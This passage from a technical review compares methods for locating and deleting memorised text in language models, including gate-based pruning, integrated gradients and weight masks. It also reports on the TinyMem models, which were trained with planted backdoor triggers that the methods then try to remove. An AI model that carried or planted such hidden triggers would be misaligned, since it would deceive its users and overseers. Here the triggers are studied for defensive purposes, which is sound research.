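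A hard-concrete gate also takes intermediate values, where the slope lies between these two extremes. The average slope over the range from 0 to 1 has magnitude 1.312, which equals the damage from removing A. Gate values aren't sampled evenly across this range, so the average slope over the samples doesn't match this figure exactly, but it doesn't depend only on the slope at one end.

### Gates against magnitude on large tasks

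The first tests of hard-concrete gates used small images. In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) tried L0 training on larger tasks and compared it with magnitude pruning, random pruning, and variational dropout, a method based on random noise. They pruned individual weights rather than neurons in an English-to-German translation Transformer and in the image classifier ResNet-50. They ran over 4,000 experiments and used the same number of training steps for every method.

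L0 training and variational dropout produced the best translation models at low to moderate sparsity, and magnitude pruning did best when few weights remained. Magnitude pruning also trained 1.24 times faster than L0 training. It achieved these results even though it removed the same fraction of every layer, while L0 training could prune some layers more than others. At 90% sparsity, L0 training kept more weights in the embeddings, the feed-forward layers and the attention outputs, and fewer in the matrices that compute attention queries and values.

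L0 training failed on ResNet-50. Across hundreds of runs, the networks either kept full accuracy without becoming sparse or became sparse and did no better than guessing. Gale and colleagues tried longer training, different starting values, other temperatures and another test-time formula. Training usually went well until the L0 term began to fall, and then accuracy collapsed.

Gale and colleagues point to the difference between training and test gates as one possible source of trouble. With the usual constants, the test-time gate is above zero whenever log α exceeds −2.4. At that value, the gate is shut in 69% of training draws. A network can therefore be sparse in training and have no weight set to zero at test time. This happened when Gale and colleagues applied their version to a wide residual network, an image classifier that Louizos and colleagues had trained on small photographs.

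The success of magnitude pruning in these experiments is weak evidence about which score is better for localisation, because the weights trained alongside the pruning and could adapt to it. Even random pruning gave reasonable translation models, which Gale and colleagues suggest may reflect the network's ability to recover from damage. A frozen model can't recover this way. A frozen weight's magnitude also stays the same whatever behaviour is under study, so magnitude pruning would select the same weights for a licence text and a poem, while a gate trained on one passage can at least respond to that passage.

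The optimisation problems are more relevant. A frozen model has fewer ways to compensate for a bad mask, so a search for important neurons could collapse as the ResNet-50 runs did. Ranking the gates avoids part of the problem, since it doesn't require any gate to be exactly zero at test time. But a ranking from a collapsed search would look the same as a ranking from a successful one. Measuring the loss on the target text with the final gates in place would reveal the failure, and repeating the search from other starting values would show how much the ranking depends on those values.

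### Learned gates in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods still learn gates but often change how the gates become binary. *SPAR* (2026), which prunes models that control robots from images and instructions, uses sigmoid gates without noise. During training, it makes the sigmoid steadily steeper, penalises departures from a target number of open gates and adds an entropy term that pushes each gate towards 0 or 1. It then removes the channels whose gate parameters are below zero and fine-tunes the rest.

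Without noise, two runs from the same starting point should give nearly the same mask, but that doesn't make the mask more correct. *SPAR* starts its gates at +1.5 for an initial set of candidate channels and −1.5 for the others. By the time the sigmoid is ten times steeper than standard, it is almost flat at both values, so a gate still at either one can hardly move. The final mask may therefore still reflect the initial choice of candidates. That is acceptable when fine-tuning follows, but a researcher looking for important units would need to show that different starting sets lead to the same units.

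Other recent work changes the behaviour that the gates must preserve. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) trains masks on a model's reports about which of ten positions, if any, contains an injected signal. Its objective uses the difference d between a smoothed maximum of the ten position scores and the score for answering "none". It trains one mask to minimise −log σ(d), which encourages the model to report a position, and another to minimise −log(1 − σ(d)), which suppresses such reports.

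The two masks can select different units. Units that are sufficient to switch a report on may not be necessary for it, so changing them may not switch it off. HARD CONCRETE trains the mask only to keep the recitation intact with as few neurons as possible, so it searches for a small sufficient set. Removing the selected neurons then tests whether they are also necessary, which the training objective does not require.

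## Testing whether the methods find the neurons behind a memorised text

SLIMMING and HARD CONCRETE will rank a model's neurons for any passage, even if the top-ranked neurons have little to do with reciting it. Chang and colleagues therefore built two benchmarks. In the injection benchmark, they train a new sentence into neurons they chose and check whether a method finds those neurons. In the deletion benchmark, they take passages that a model memorised in pretraining, remove the neurons a method selects, and measure how much the model forgets. The work dates from 2023 and was presented at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in June 2024.

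### Three scores for comparison

The benchmarks compare the two gate methods with three other scores. ZERO-OUT removes one neuron at a time and scores it by how much the loss on the passage rises. ACTIVATIONS ranks neurons by how strongly they activate on the passage and ignores the loss. It needs only one run of the model, which takes about 0.3 seconds for Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters.

**Integrated gradients**, which Damai Dai and colleagues had used to find neurons for single facts, takes longer to explain. Because a single gradient reflects only small changes, the method starts with a layer's whole hidden vector h at zero, scales it up to its normal value, and averages the slopes along the way:

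score of neuron i = hᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αh)/∂hᵢ dα

Here P(αh) is the probability of the correct next token when the layer's hidden vector is α times its normal value. The final score is the average over all the tokens in the passage's continuation. Chang and colleagues used 20 values of α and found that using up to 300 didn't help. One passage took about 43 minutes on Pythia-6.9B.

In the Dublin example, neurons A and B each supply the one unit of push that the answer needs, and ZERO-OUT scores both at 0. Integrated gradients can score them higher. Suppose the word's probability rises in proportion to the total push, reaches 1 at one unit, and then stays there. If the neurons are in the same layer, integrated gradients scales them together, and the probability reaches 1 when α is ½. The slope for each neuron is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each scores 0.5. If they are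 in different layers, the method scales one while the other keeps supplying its full unit. The probability then stays at 1, so both score 0, as they do with ZERO-OUT. SLIMMING and HARD CONCRETE adjust the gates in all layers at once, so they can also detect when neurons in different layers back each other up.

### The injection test

The injection test uses 156 sentences that define things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The training data for all the models was collected before then. For each sentence, Chang and colleagues took a fresh copy of the model and chose 1% or 0.1% of its feed-forward output vectors vᵢ at random. They trained only those vectors until the average loss on the sentence fell below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 95% per token. Each method then selected a fixed percentage of the neurons in every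 layer. Recall is the share of the trained neurons that the method selected.

With 0.1% of the vectors trained and 0.5% of the neurons selected, the results were as follows.

| Model | Neurons trained | Recall, HARD CONCRETE | Recall, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 37 | 93.7% | 84.8% |
| GPT2-XL | 307 | 68.0% | 29.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 328 | 86.7% | 30.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 524 | 82.3% | 39.6% |

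Both methods find far more of the trained neurons than a random selection would, since its recall would be 0.5%. But they select five times as many neurons as were trained, so even with perfect recall, 80% of the selected neurons would be wrong. On Pythia-6.9B, about one in six of the neurons that HARD CONCRETE selected had been trained.

Recall is lower when the selection is as small as the trained set, but part of that drop comes from the design of the test. Chang and colleagues scattered the trained vectors across the whole model at random, so some layers of GPT-2, the smallest model, received one or two and others five or six. A method that takes exactly three neurons from every layer could find at most about 78% of them, however good its scores were. In a repeat with new random choices, the pruning methods HARD CONCRETE and SLIMMING found 57.9% and 59.6% at this size, only slightly more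 than the 54.0% found by integrated gradients.

Selecting the same percentage of neurons from every layer helps in this test because, on average, every layer received the same percentage of trained vectors. Nobody knows whether a passage learned in pretraining is spread that evenly across layers. Chang and colleagues also ranked all the neurons in a model together and selected the top 0.5%.

| Method | GPT-2 | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
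|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARD CONCRETE | **96.4%** | **63.6%** | **85.9%** | 55.8% |
| SLIMMING | 95.4% | 54.0% | 73.6% | **64.3%** |
| ZERO-OUT | 91.9% | 31.1% | 25.8% | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 75.5% | 6.0% | 21.9% | 28.9% |
| ACTIVATIONS | 23.4% | 6.7% | 40.5% | 50.2% |

The pruning methods still come first on every model, but HARD CONCRETE's recall on Pythia-6.9B drops from 82.3% to 55.8%, below SLIMMING's. ACTIVATIONS beats integrated gradients on both Pythia models, as it did when the methods selected neurons layer by layer. This doesn't fit Chang and colleagues' overall ranking, which puts ACTIVATIONS last.

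Recall measures a method's success only if the trained neurons are the ones that produce the sentence. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use all the vectors they trained. In Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% of the vectors contain about two million weights, which is a lot for a single sentence. If a method correctly gives an unused vector a low score, its recall falls. Chang and colleagues suggest that training fewer vectors reduces this problem, and every method did have higher recall when 0.1% of the vectors were trained than when 1% were.

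The opposite error is also possible. The model needs many untrained neurons to recite the sentence, because they produce the signals that the trained vectors respond to. A method that ranks these neurons highly may correctly identify neurons that the recitation depends on, but they count as mistakes in the benchmark.

The injection test also has no comparison text. A vector that training has changed a lot might score highly on any sentence, in which case the method would be detecting the change rather than the memory. Running each method on an unrelated sentence in the same altered model would show whether the trained neurons still scored highest.

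### The deletion test

For the deletion test, Chang and colleagues collected 500 memorised passages for each Pythia model. An automatic search found fewer than ten for GPT2-XL, so they gathered 100 by hand, including famous poems, speeches and the order of the zodiac signs. They selected a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer except the lowest and set those neurons' activations to zero. They then measured accuracy, the share of the continuation's tokens that the model ranks first when given the correct text up to that point. Before deletion, accuracy was about 99% or higher on all three models.

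The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing 0.5% of the neurons. "Other" is the drop on the other memorised passages, a measure of collateral damage.

| Method | GPT2-XL, target | GPT2-XL, other | Pythia-2.8B, target | Pythia-2.8B, other | Pythia-6.9B, target | Pythia-6.9B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARD CONCRETE | 57.1 | 4.8 | **53.2** | 10.5 | **57.7** | 14.7 |
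| SLIMMING | **57.8** | 6.4 | 45.1 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| ZERO-OUT | 46.1 | 4.8 | 25.9 | 2.5 | not run | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | **3.4** | 30.3 | **2.1** | 32.3 | **4.9** |
| ACTIVATIONS | 29.5 | 4.7 | 25.5 | 6.1 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

ZERO-OUT has no result for the largest model because scoring 500 passages would have taken about 177 days on one graphics card.

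All five methods found neurons that mattered much more to the target than random neurons did. The selected neurons also mattered more to the target than to other passages or ordinary text. On Pythia-6.9B, removing the neurons HARD CONCRETE selected raised perplexity on random text from 5.24 to 5.76.

A drop of 57.7 points leaves Pythia-6.9B with an accuracy of about 42% on the target, but some of that may not come from memory, because a model can predict many tokens correctly in text it has never memorised. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a smaller Pythia model early in its training. That model ranked the correct token first more than 80% of the time in passages it would end up memorising, almost double the rate in comparison passages. If Pythia-6.9B would get around 40% of the tokens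 right without any memory of the passage, HARD CONCRETE's selection may have removed nearly all of what the model had memorised. Chang and colleagues couldn't measure this directly because they had no version of the model that had never seen the passage.

### Collateral damage at equal forgetting

HARD CONCRETE damages other passages more than integrated gradients does, but it also erases much more of the target passage. To separate the two effects, we can compare HARD CONCRETE after removing 0.1% of neurons with integrated gradients after removing 0.5%, because both then erase roughly the same amount of the target.

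| Model | HARD CONCRETE at 0.1%, target / other | Integrated gradients at 0.5%, target / other | HARD CONCRETE, other, adjusted to equal forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 34.6 / 2.4 | 40.8 / 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 29.0 / 3.7 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 29.2 / 3.8 | 32.3 / 4.9 | 5.0 |

The last column gives HARD CONCRETE's collateral damage at the point where it erases as much of the target as integrated gradients does, linearly interpolated between its results at 0.1% and 0.5%. At that point, it does no more damage than integrated gradients on GPT2-XL and Pythia-6.9B, but about twice as much on Pythia-2.8B. The same calculation for SLIMMING gives damage of 4.6, 5.0 and 6.6 points, worse than integrated gradients on all three models, so learning gates does not by itself make a selection more specific.

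HARD CONCRETE's highest-ranked neurons were the most specific to the target. On Pythia-6.9B, removing the top 0.1% of neurons lowered the score on the target by 29.2 points and on other passages by 3.8. Removing the next 0.4% lowered these scores by a further 28.5 and 10.9 points. Testing a ranking by removing a fixed percentage of neurons can therefore make it look less specific than its top neurons are.

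### Related texts

Averaging the damage to other passages hides which texts were affected together. In GPT2-XL, removing the neurons for one postal address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses. The same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible, and one small set of neurons affected the model's recall of both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. All the methods confused similar groups of texts.

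Chang and colleagues offer two explanations. The methods may fail to separate the neurons for one text from those for another, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts. They found web pages that quoted several of the poems and books together, so GPT2-XL may have learned some of these texts side by side. If two texts share neurons, removing the right neurons for one should also damage the other, so the damage wouldn't show that the method had chosen the wrong neurons. Training the gates to forget one address and keep another could test this. If the search found a small set of neurons whose removal did both, the texts would not depend entirely on shared neurons. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the search might have missed such a set.

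### The spread over layers

Chang and colleagues also tested whether a passage's neurons are concentrated in one layer. They ranked neurons with integrated gradients and compared removing the top 0.1% in 47 of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, about 300 neurons in total, with removing the top 300 from one layer at a time. Removing neurons across the 47 layers erased more of the target passage than removing them from any single layer except the lowest. Removing the lowest layer's top 300 erased even more, but it also badly damaged the other passages, which suggests that this layer does general processing. With ZERO-OUT and ACTIVATIONS, removing neurons across the layers erased more of the target than removing five times as many from a single layer, except for layers near the bottom.

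These results count against the idea that a single layer stores the passage, but they don't show that the memory is spread over all 47 layers, because five or ten important layers could produce the same result. Removing the top neurons from groups of neighbouring layers would narrow down how many layers matter. SLIMMING and HARD CONCRETE have no single-layer results because they learn all the gates together, and restricting them to one layer would require a new search.

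### Why the pruning methods did better

Chang and colleagues think the pruning methods do better because they learn to mask many neurons at once, while the other methods consider each neuron individually. The ZERO-OUT results provide some evidence for this. ZERO-OUT directly measures the effect of removing each neuron, yet removing its top-ranked neurons together erases less of the passage than removing those HARD CONCRETE selects.

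The injection test supports the same explanation. When Chang and colleagues trained 37 neurons in GPT-2 and ranked all layers together, ZERO-OUT had a recall of 91.9% and HARD CONCRETE 96.4%. When they trained ten times as many neurons and selected ten times as many, recall fell to 52.7% for ZERO-OUT but only to 88.0% for HARD CONCRETE. Each neuron probably makes less difference by itself when the text is stored across more of them.

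However, numerical error could produce the same pattern. If many single-neuron effects are smaller than the rounding error, as Mishra found in another model, a ZERO-OUT ranking may fail because it is noisy, even if the neurons hardly interact. Repeating the ranking at higher numerical precision would help to separate these explanations. Also, integrated gradients doesn't treat neurons individually, since it scales a whole layer together.

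Chang and colleagues adjusted the pruning methods' settings for each model, which may also have favoured those methods. ZERO-OUT and ACTIVATIONS have no comparable settings, and the only setting tuned for integrated gradients made no difference. A pruning method might do less well on an unfamiliar model if run with its original settings.

Even if joint training explains the advantage, the gates are trained to find a sufficient set of neurons, while the deletion test checks whether the selected neurons are necessary. A good sufficient set can therefore do poorly in a deletion test. In the earlier example of two duplicate neurons, the best L0 mask keeps only one. Removing it raises the loss by 0.15, but removing both raises it by 0.6.

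The large drops in accuracy show that the model depends on the selected neurons as a group. They don't show that each neuron in the group matters, or that another group of the same size would have less effect.

### Zero ablation and attention

Chang and colleagues removed neurons only by setting them to zero, which also removes any nearly constant signal that the model needs for everything. Yavuz's capital-city neurons supplied such a signal. Zeroing them weakened the model's preference for the right answer by 24% on ten new questions, almost as much as on the ten questions he had used to choose the neurons.

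The comparison with other passages limits this problem in the deletion test. If all passages depended equally on the same constant signal, removing it would damage the target and the others equally. On Pythia-6.9B, the target lost 43 points more than the others, which such a signal can't easily explain. But the signal could account for some of the 14.7 points that the others lost, and mean ablation would help show how much.

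The benchmarks also cover only feed-forward neurons, on the assumption that feed-forward layers matter most for memorised text. Later work casts some doubt on this assumption. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) reviews several studies that link memorisation to attention. One links it to a particular attention head in the lower layers. In another, switching off attention blocks in the highest layers reduced memorisation while preserving performance.

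Eichin and colleagues also found that attention was important for memorisation in Pythia models. They estimated how much each weight helped the model learn memorised passages, then set the weights with the largest estimated contributions to zero. Zeroing a very small share of the weights, excluding the input embeddings, stopped the model from reciting the passages, and most of those weights were in attention layers. The average loss on comparison text rose by less than 0.1 in the smaller interventions. In models with up to one billion parameters, changing a single attention head was enough to stop the recitation.

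The two studies measure forgetting differently. Eichin and colleagues counted a passage as memorised only if the model reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly, so a single wrong token counted as forgetting. Before changing any weights, they found that 10–20% of the passages an earlier study had listed as memorised failed this strict test, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. Results from this test are therefore not comparable with a 57.7-point drop in token accuracy.

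They also do not show that the feed-forward neurons Chang and colleagues found are unimportant. Eichin and colleagues describe a mechanism in a first-layer attention head that many memorised passages share. Removing it could stop the model from reciting any of them, even if feed-forward neurons store the information specific to each passage. In the same study, the learning of memorised passages was most concentrated in the feed-forward layers, even though removing attention weights did so much damage. A search with gates on both heads and neurons could test whether the model needs both to recite a passage.

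### Newer models and text inserted during training

Chang and colleagues repeated the injection test on GPT-2 with 328 sentences from 2021 to 2023 and got nearly the same recall. However, they tested only GPT-2 and Pythia models, which use the original ungated feed-forward layer. They released their code and the memorised passages, but no published study seems to have repeated either benchmark on newer models. It is unknown whether HARD CONCRETE would keep its lead in a model with gated layers, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3.

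The Hubble models could provide a better deletion test. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models with one and eight billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, using a design based on Llama 3. They trained the models in pairs, one on an ordinary collection of English text and the other on the same text with added book passages, biographies and test questions. They inserted each added text a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256, and removed other copies of it from the training data.

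The untouched model's accuracy on a passage shows how many tokens a similar model can predict without having seen the passage. If removing the selected neurons from the altered model lowered its accuracy to that level, the model would have lost roughly what it had memorised. Accuracy below that level would suggest that the removal had also harmed ordinary prediction. Researchers also know how many times each passage was inserted, so they could check whether text the model saw 256 times depends on different neurons from text it saw 16 times.

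Hubble would also help test interference between related texts. Some of its biographies fill a fixed template with randomly chosen facts, so web pages that mention the same people together can't explain interference between them, though the shared template could. Comparing the damage to other biographies with the damage to inserted book passages would show how much of the interference is specific to biographies.

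Wei and colleagues used a similar design to test three methods for making models forget, none of which selects neurons with gates. They used each method to try to erase half of the texts inserted 256 times while keeping the other half. All three also damaged the model's memory of the texts it was supposed to keep. Wei and colleagues suggest that the random biographies could help researchers find out whether particular parameters store particular knowledge.

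Hubble doesn't show which neurons store an inserted text, because training could change every weight in the model. The injection test specifies which neurons were trained, but it may create an unnatural kind of memory. Researchers could combine the two by injecting a biography into chosen neurons of the untouched model and comparing that model with the altered one, which learned the same biography in pretraining. If removing the top-ranked neurons had very different effects in the two models, high recall on injected text would be weak evidence that a method can find memories formed in pretraining.

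## Deleting memorised text by neuron and by weight

Chang and colleagues removed one passage at a time, but a developer who wants a model to stop reciting private or copyrighted text may need to remove hundreds of passages with a single edit. Sakarvadia and colleagues compared eleven removal methods, five that used the neuron scores from Chang and colleagues' benchmarks and six that scored individual weights. They concluded that weight-based methods remove memorised text better than neuron-based ones.

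### Planted memories in small models

Deletion methods are slow to test on large models, and few public models come with a list of the texts they have memorised. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore trained TinyMem, a set of GPT-2-style models with only 418,000 to 9.6 million parameters. Some learned number sequences, such as repeated multiplication by 7, and others learned text from Wikipedia.

The training data contained two kinds of planted artefact. A noise artefact is an ordinary sequence with random errors, so 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11. A model counts as having memorised it if, given the first 50 tokens of the correct version, it produces exactly the next 50 tokens of the noisy one. A backdoor artefact contains a trigger followed by a single repeated token. For the number models, the backdoor test used sequences held out of training, so it measured whether a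 model had learned the trigger's rule rather than whether it could recite a particular text.

### Subnet and BalancedSubnet

Subnet learns a mask over individual weights by giving each weight a learned score, which starts at a random value. At every step, it removes the K weights whose scores are largest in absolute value and measures the loss on the memorised sequences. It then uses the straight-through estimator to adjust the scores to raise this loss, so unlike HARD CONCRETE, it directly optimises the damage from removal.

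BalancedSubnet adds a term that protects other text. It minimises

w · ℓ(ordinary text) − (1 − w) · ℓ(memorised text)

where w sets the balance between the two losses. Suppose removing one weight raises the loss on memorised text by 3 and on ordinary text by 2, while removing another raises them by 2 and 0.1. Subnet would remove the first. With w = 0.5, the two removals change BalancedSubnet's objective by −0.5 and −0.95, so it would remove the second.

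The table gives results for TinyMem models with four layers. Each cell shows the percentage of artefacts still memorised, followed by accuracy on ordinary number sequences (higher is better) or perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better).

| Method | Numbers, noise | Numbers, backdoor | Wikipedia, noise | Wikipedia, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.7 / 97.0 | 99.5 / 97.0 | 13.1 / 56.9 | 100 / 63.2 |
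| HARD CONCRETE | 9.1 / 94.7 | 0.2 / 96.9 | 0 / 69.9 | 100 / 63.0 |
| ACTIVATIONS | 0 / 87.4 | 0 / 96.4 | 0 / 58.9 | 100 / 63.2 |
| ZERO-OUT | 29.3 / 92.9 | 99.5 / 97.0 | 0 / 57.3 | 100 / 63.0 |
| Second Order Unlearning | 0.8 / 87.0 | 49.1 / 76.1 | 1.3 / 58.9 | 100 / 63.1 |
| Subnet | 0.8 / 92.8 | 1.1 / 61.6 | 0 / 60.4 | 96.8 / 109.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.1 / 96.1 | 0 / 96.8 | 0 / 57.2 | 0 / 71.9 |

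BalancedSubnet is the only method that works in all four settings. Second Order Unlearning, which deletes the weights with the highest Optimal Brain Surgeon scores, does well only on noise in the Wikipedia model. It leaves half of the number model's backdoors in place and lowers accuracy by 21 points. It is also slower, taking 313 seconds on the number model with noise, compared with 6 for BalancedSubnet.

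These results don't show that deleting by weight is generally better than deleting by neuron. HARD CONCRETE and ACTIVATIONS remove the number model's backdoors almost completely while lowering accuracy by less than one point, whereas Subnet lowers it by 35 points.

### The Pythia models

Sakarvadia and colleagues then tried most of the methods on two Pythia models, using the passages Chang and colleagues collected. They left out Second Order Unlearning, integrated gradients and ZERO-OUT because these needed too much time or memory. They counted a passage as memorised only if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 40 exactly. By this strict test, the smaller model had memorised only 53.5% of its passages before any deletion.

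They ran each method with several settings, added the percentage change in the share of passages memorised to the percentage change in perplexity, and kept the result with the lowest sum. The "combined" columns give this sum, calculated from their results, and lower is better.

| Method | Unit | 2.8B, memorised / perplexity | 2.8B, combined | 6.9B, memorised / perplexity | 6.9B, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
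| Original model | | 53.5% / 22.0 | 0 | 89.3% / 19.5 | 0 |
| HARD CONCRETE | Neuron | 8.7% / 31.8 | −39 | 13.7% / 27.0 | −46 |
| SLIMMING | Neuron | 31.9% / 23.2 | −35 | 58.0% / 20.1 | −32 |
| ACTIVATIONS | Neuron | 8.9% / 27.9 | −56 | 7.1% / 25.5 | −61 |
| Greedy | Weight | 4.4% / 32.4 | −45 | 1.4% / 34.6 | −21 |
| Durable | Weight | 6.9% / 35.5 | −26 | 6.1% / 33.1 | −23 |
| Subnet | Weight | 9.9% / 30.1 | −45 | 3.2% / 29.4 | −45 |
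| BalancedSubnet | Weight | 9.1% / 23.0 | **−78** | 6.5% / 22.7 | **−76** |

Durable removes the weights with the largest loss gradients on the memorised text. Greedy also uses gradients, but it removes one weight at a time and takes ordinary text into account.

### Whether weights beat neurons

Sakarvadia and colleagues pooled each method's best runs from four points in Pythia's training and found that the weight-based methods removed more memorised text. They think this is because weights are smaller units than neurons, which is plausible. If one neuron helps with both a memorised passage and ordinary grammar, a neuron gate has to keep or remove both uses, but a weight mask could remove only the input weights through which the passage activates the neuron.

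But when perplexity is also considered, ACTIVATIONS beats every weight-based method except BalancedSubnet on both models. HARD CONCRETE and Subnet perform about equally on the larger model and differ only slightly on the smaller one. Subnet and BalancedSubnet give the clearest comparison because both mask weights and train the mask in the same way. On Pythia-2.8B they leave almost the same share of passages memorised, but Subnet raises perplexity by 8.1 and BalancedSubnet by 1.0. Most of BalancedSubnet's advantage therefore seems to come from its protecting term, which none of the neuron-based methods in the study had.

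Greedy raised perplexity a lot even though its objective includes ordinary text. This may be because it scores each weight by the absolute value of the gradient of the combined loss. A weight that matters only for ordinary text can therefore score as high as one that matters only for memorised text, and Greedy may delete it. Sakarvadia and colleagues also had time to try only one setting for Greedy on these models.

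BalancedSubnet succeeds at deleting the passages, but its mask does not necessarily reliably show where they are stored. Subnet and BalancedSubnet removed roughly 2–10% of the weights in the Pythia models. For the smaller model, even 2% is about 56 million weights, or 2,800 for every token in the 505 continuations. Many of these weights may have nothing to do with the passages. The mask always removes K weights, and a weight that hardly affects either loss receives almost no gradient, so whether it is removed may depend on its random starting number.

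### Why activation size did so well

When Chang and colleagues removed single passages from Pythia-6.9B, ACTIVATIONS came last, but here it clearly beats HARD CONCRETE. Sakarvadia and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but several differences between the two tests could have contributed.

First, they probably removed all the passages together, because their algorithms for the weight-based methods take the whole set at once and they report one perplexity and one running time per method. A small set of neurons that can produce 500 different passages must include many that support language in general. HARD CONCRETE would then lose its main advantage, finding neurons specific to one text.

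HARD CONCRETE may also have had too little training, judging by its running times. On Pythia-6.9B, Sakarvadia and colleagues report that it took 58 seconds for their larger set of passages, while Chang and colleagues report about a minute for a single passage. ACTIVATIONS took 21 seconds for the larger set and 0.3 seconds for the single passage. If the computers were similar, ACTIVATIONS did about 70 times as much work for the larger set, but HARD CONCRETE did no more than it had for one passage.

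Finally, crude damage looks like effective deletion under the strict test of exact recitation. When Chang and colleagues used ACTIVATIONS to delete one passage, the model's accuracy on other passages fell by 8.1 points, to about 91% of tokens. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would reproduce 40 tokens in a row only about 2% of the time. The true figure would be higher because errors tend to cluster, but damage that Chang and colleagues counted as collateral could still look like nearly complete forgetting on this test. Running both methods on sets of 1, 10, 100 and 500 passages, and measuring both token accuracy and exact recitation, would show which of these differences matters most.

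### Neuron gates with a protecting term

In *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) used hard-concrete gates to find "privacy neurons", which they hold responsible for reciting personal information. They gated feed-forward neurons and the outputs of the attention queries, keys and values. They trained the gates to lower the probability of the private tokens, with a protecting term to keep the loss on the training corpus low. The penalty counts closed gates rather than open ones, so the search is for a small set of neurons necessary for the recitation, rather than a small set sufficient for it.

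They tested two GPT-Neo models on the Enron emails and a collection of European human-rights cases. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, closing the selected gates had these effects on accuracy, the share of tokens predicted correctly.

| Text | Private information, before → after | Other text, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 52.2% → 17.7% | 67.1% → 63.2% |
| Human-rights cases | 63.3% → 20.0% | 80.0% → 74.7% |

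Neuron gates can therefore remove much of this information with moderate collateral damage. Chen and colleagues don't report results for the gates without the protecting term or compare them with a weight mask, so we can't tell whether removing neurons rather than weights matters more than the protecting term. One could test this directly by training neuron gates and weight masks on the same passages with the same protecting term, then comparing perplexity when both have forgotten the same amount.

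It is also unclear whether these neurons hold particular memories. The neurons selected for two separate sets of dates overlapped heavily, but those selected for dates overlapped less with those selected for other categories. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons are specific to a category of private information. But the gates may have weakened the model's ability to produce dates or names of any kind. In one example, the edited model wrote "the" where the original had given people's names. The control text excluded private information, so it could not reveal this problem. Checking whether the edited model can still repeat a new name given in its prompt would help distinguish the two explanations.

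### Deleting the flattest directions

A protecting term needs a list of passages to remove. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) delete memorised text with a method that uses such a list only to choose settings, such as which layers to edit. The method depends on a difference between the curvature of the loss on one passage and the average curvature over many passages.

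The loss on a memorised passage often curves steeply, because small changes to certain weights stop the model from reciting it. But the steep directions differ from passage to passage. For example, if one direction in weight space has a curvature of 100 on one passage in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, and another has a curvature of 1 on all of them, their average curvatures are 0.01 and 1. The direction that matters most to the memorised passage is therefore almost flat on average, while directions shared by many texts remain curved.

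Merullo and colleagues estimate the average curvature with the Kronecker factors A and G, computed on about 20 million tokens. They split each weight matrix into components, each built from one eigenvector of G and one of A. Each eigenvector is a pattern of inputs or gradients that is uncorrelated with the other patterns. A component's curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. They keep just enough of the highest-curvature components to account for 60% of the total curvature and delete the rest.

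The method of Merullo and colleagues resembles ordinary compression, which also removes the parts of a model that matter least on average text. Under the Kronecker approximation, the components have no cross terms, so Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon would both give a component of size c and curvature λμ a saliency of ½λμc². Merullo and colleagues leave out c² and rank components by curvature alone.

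They applied the method to three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data is public, and compared it with BalancedSubnet. Before editing, the model recited 99.9% of a set of passages from its training corpus and 99.9% of a set of historical quotations.

| Edit | Corpus passages still recited | Quotations still recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
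| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Merullo and colleagues count the removed quotations as a success for their curvature method, because they want to suppress memorised text in general. For localisation, the result is closer to a failure. BalancedSubnet was trained on corpus passages, so the quotations it removed were an unintended side effect, and the curvature method removed about twice as many. The curvature method finds parts of the network that memorised texts tend to use, not the parts responsible for any one text.

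The edit in the last row deletes the components with the smallest singular values, a matrix version of magnitude pruning that uses no gradients. It does about as well as the curvature-based edit on the 7B model, which also raises doubts about how much the curvature estimate contributes. The curvature-based edit has a clearer advantage on the 1B model, where it leaves 27.7% of the quotations, compared with 39.6% for the singular-value edit.

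Perplexity does not capture all the damage an edit does. After the curvature edit, the 7B model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning tasks and 93–99% on questions whose answers were in the prompt, but only 74–86% on questions that required recalling facts and 66–74% on arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorises arithmetic problems or solves them using directions that few other tasks use. In either case, a protecting term computed on random text would give these rare abilities little weight. BalancedSubnet's low perplexity on Pythia is therefore limited evidence that it removed only memorised text.

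### Whether memories are separable at all

If a model stores a passage in the same weights it needs for ordinary language, even a perfect importance score can't find units whose removal would delete the passage without harming ordinary language. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested this in *Memorization Sinks* by training models with 344 million parameters on short children's stories. One version of the training data repeated 100 of the stories 128 times each, and the other also attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then removed neurons using HARD CONCRETE and integrated gradients.

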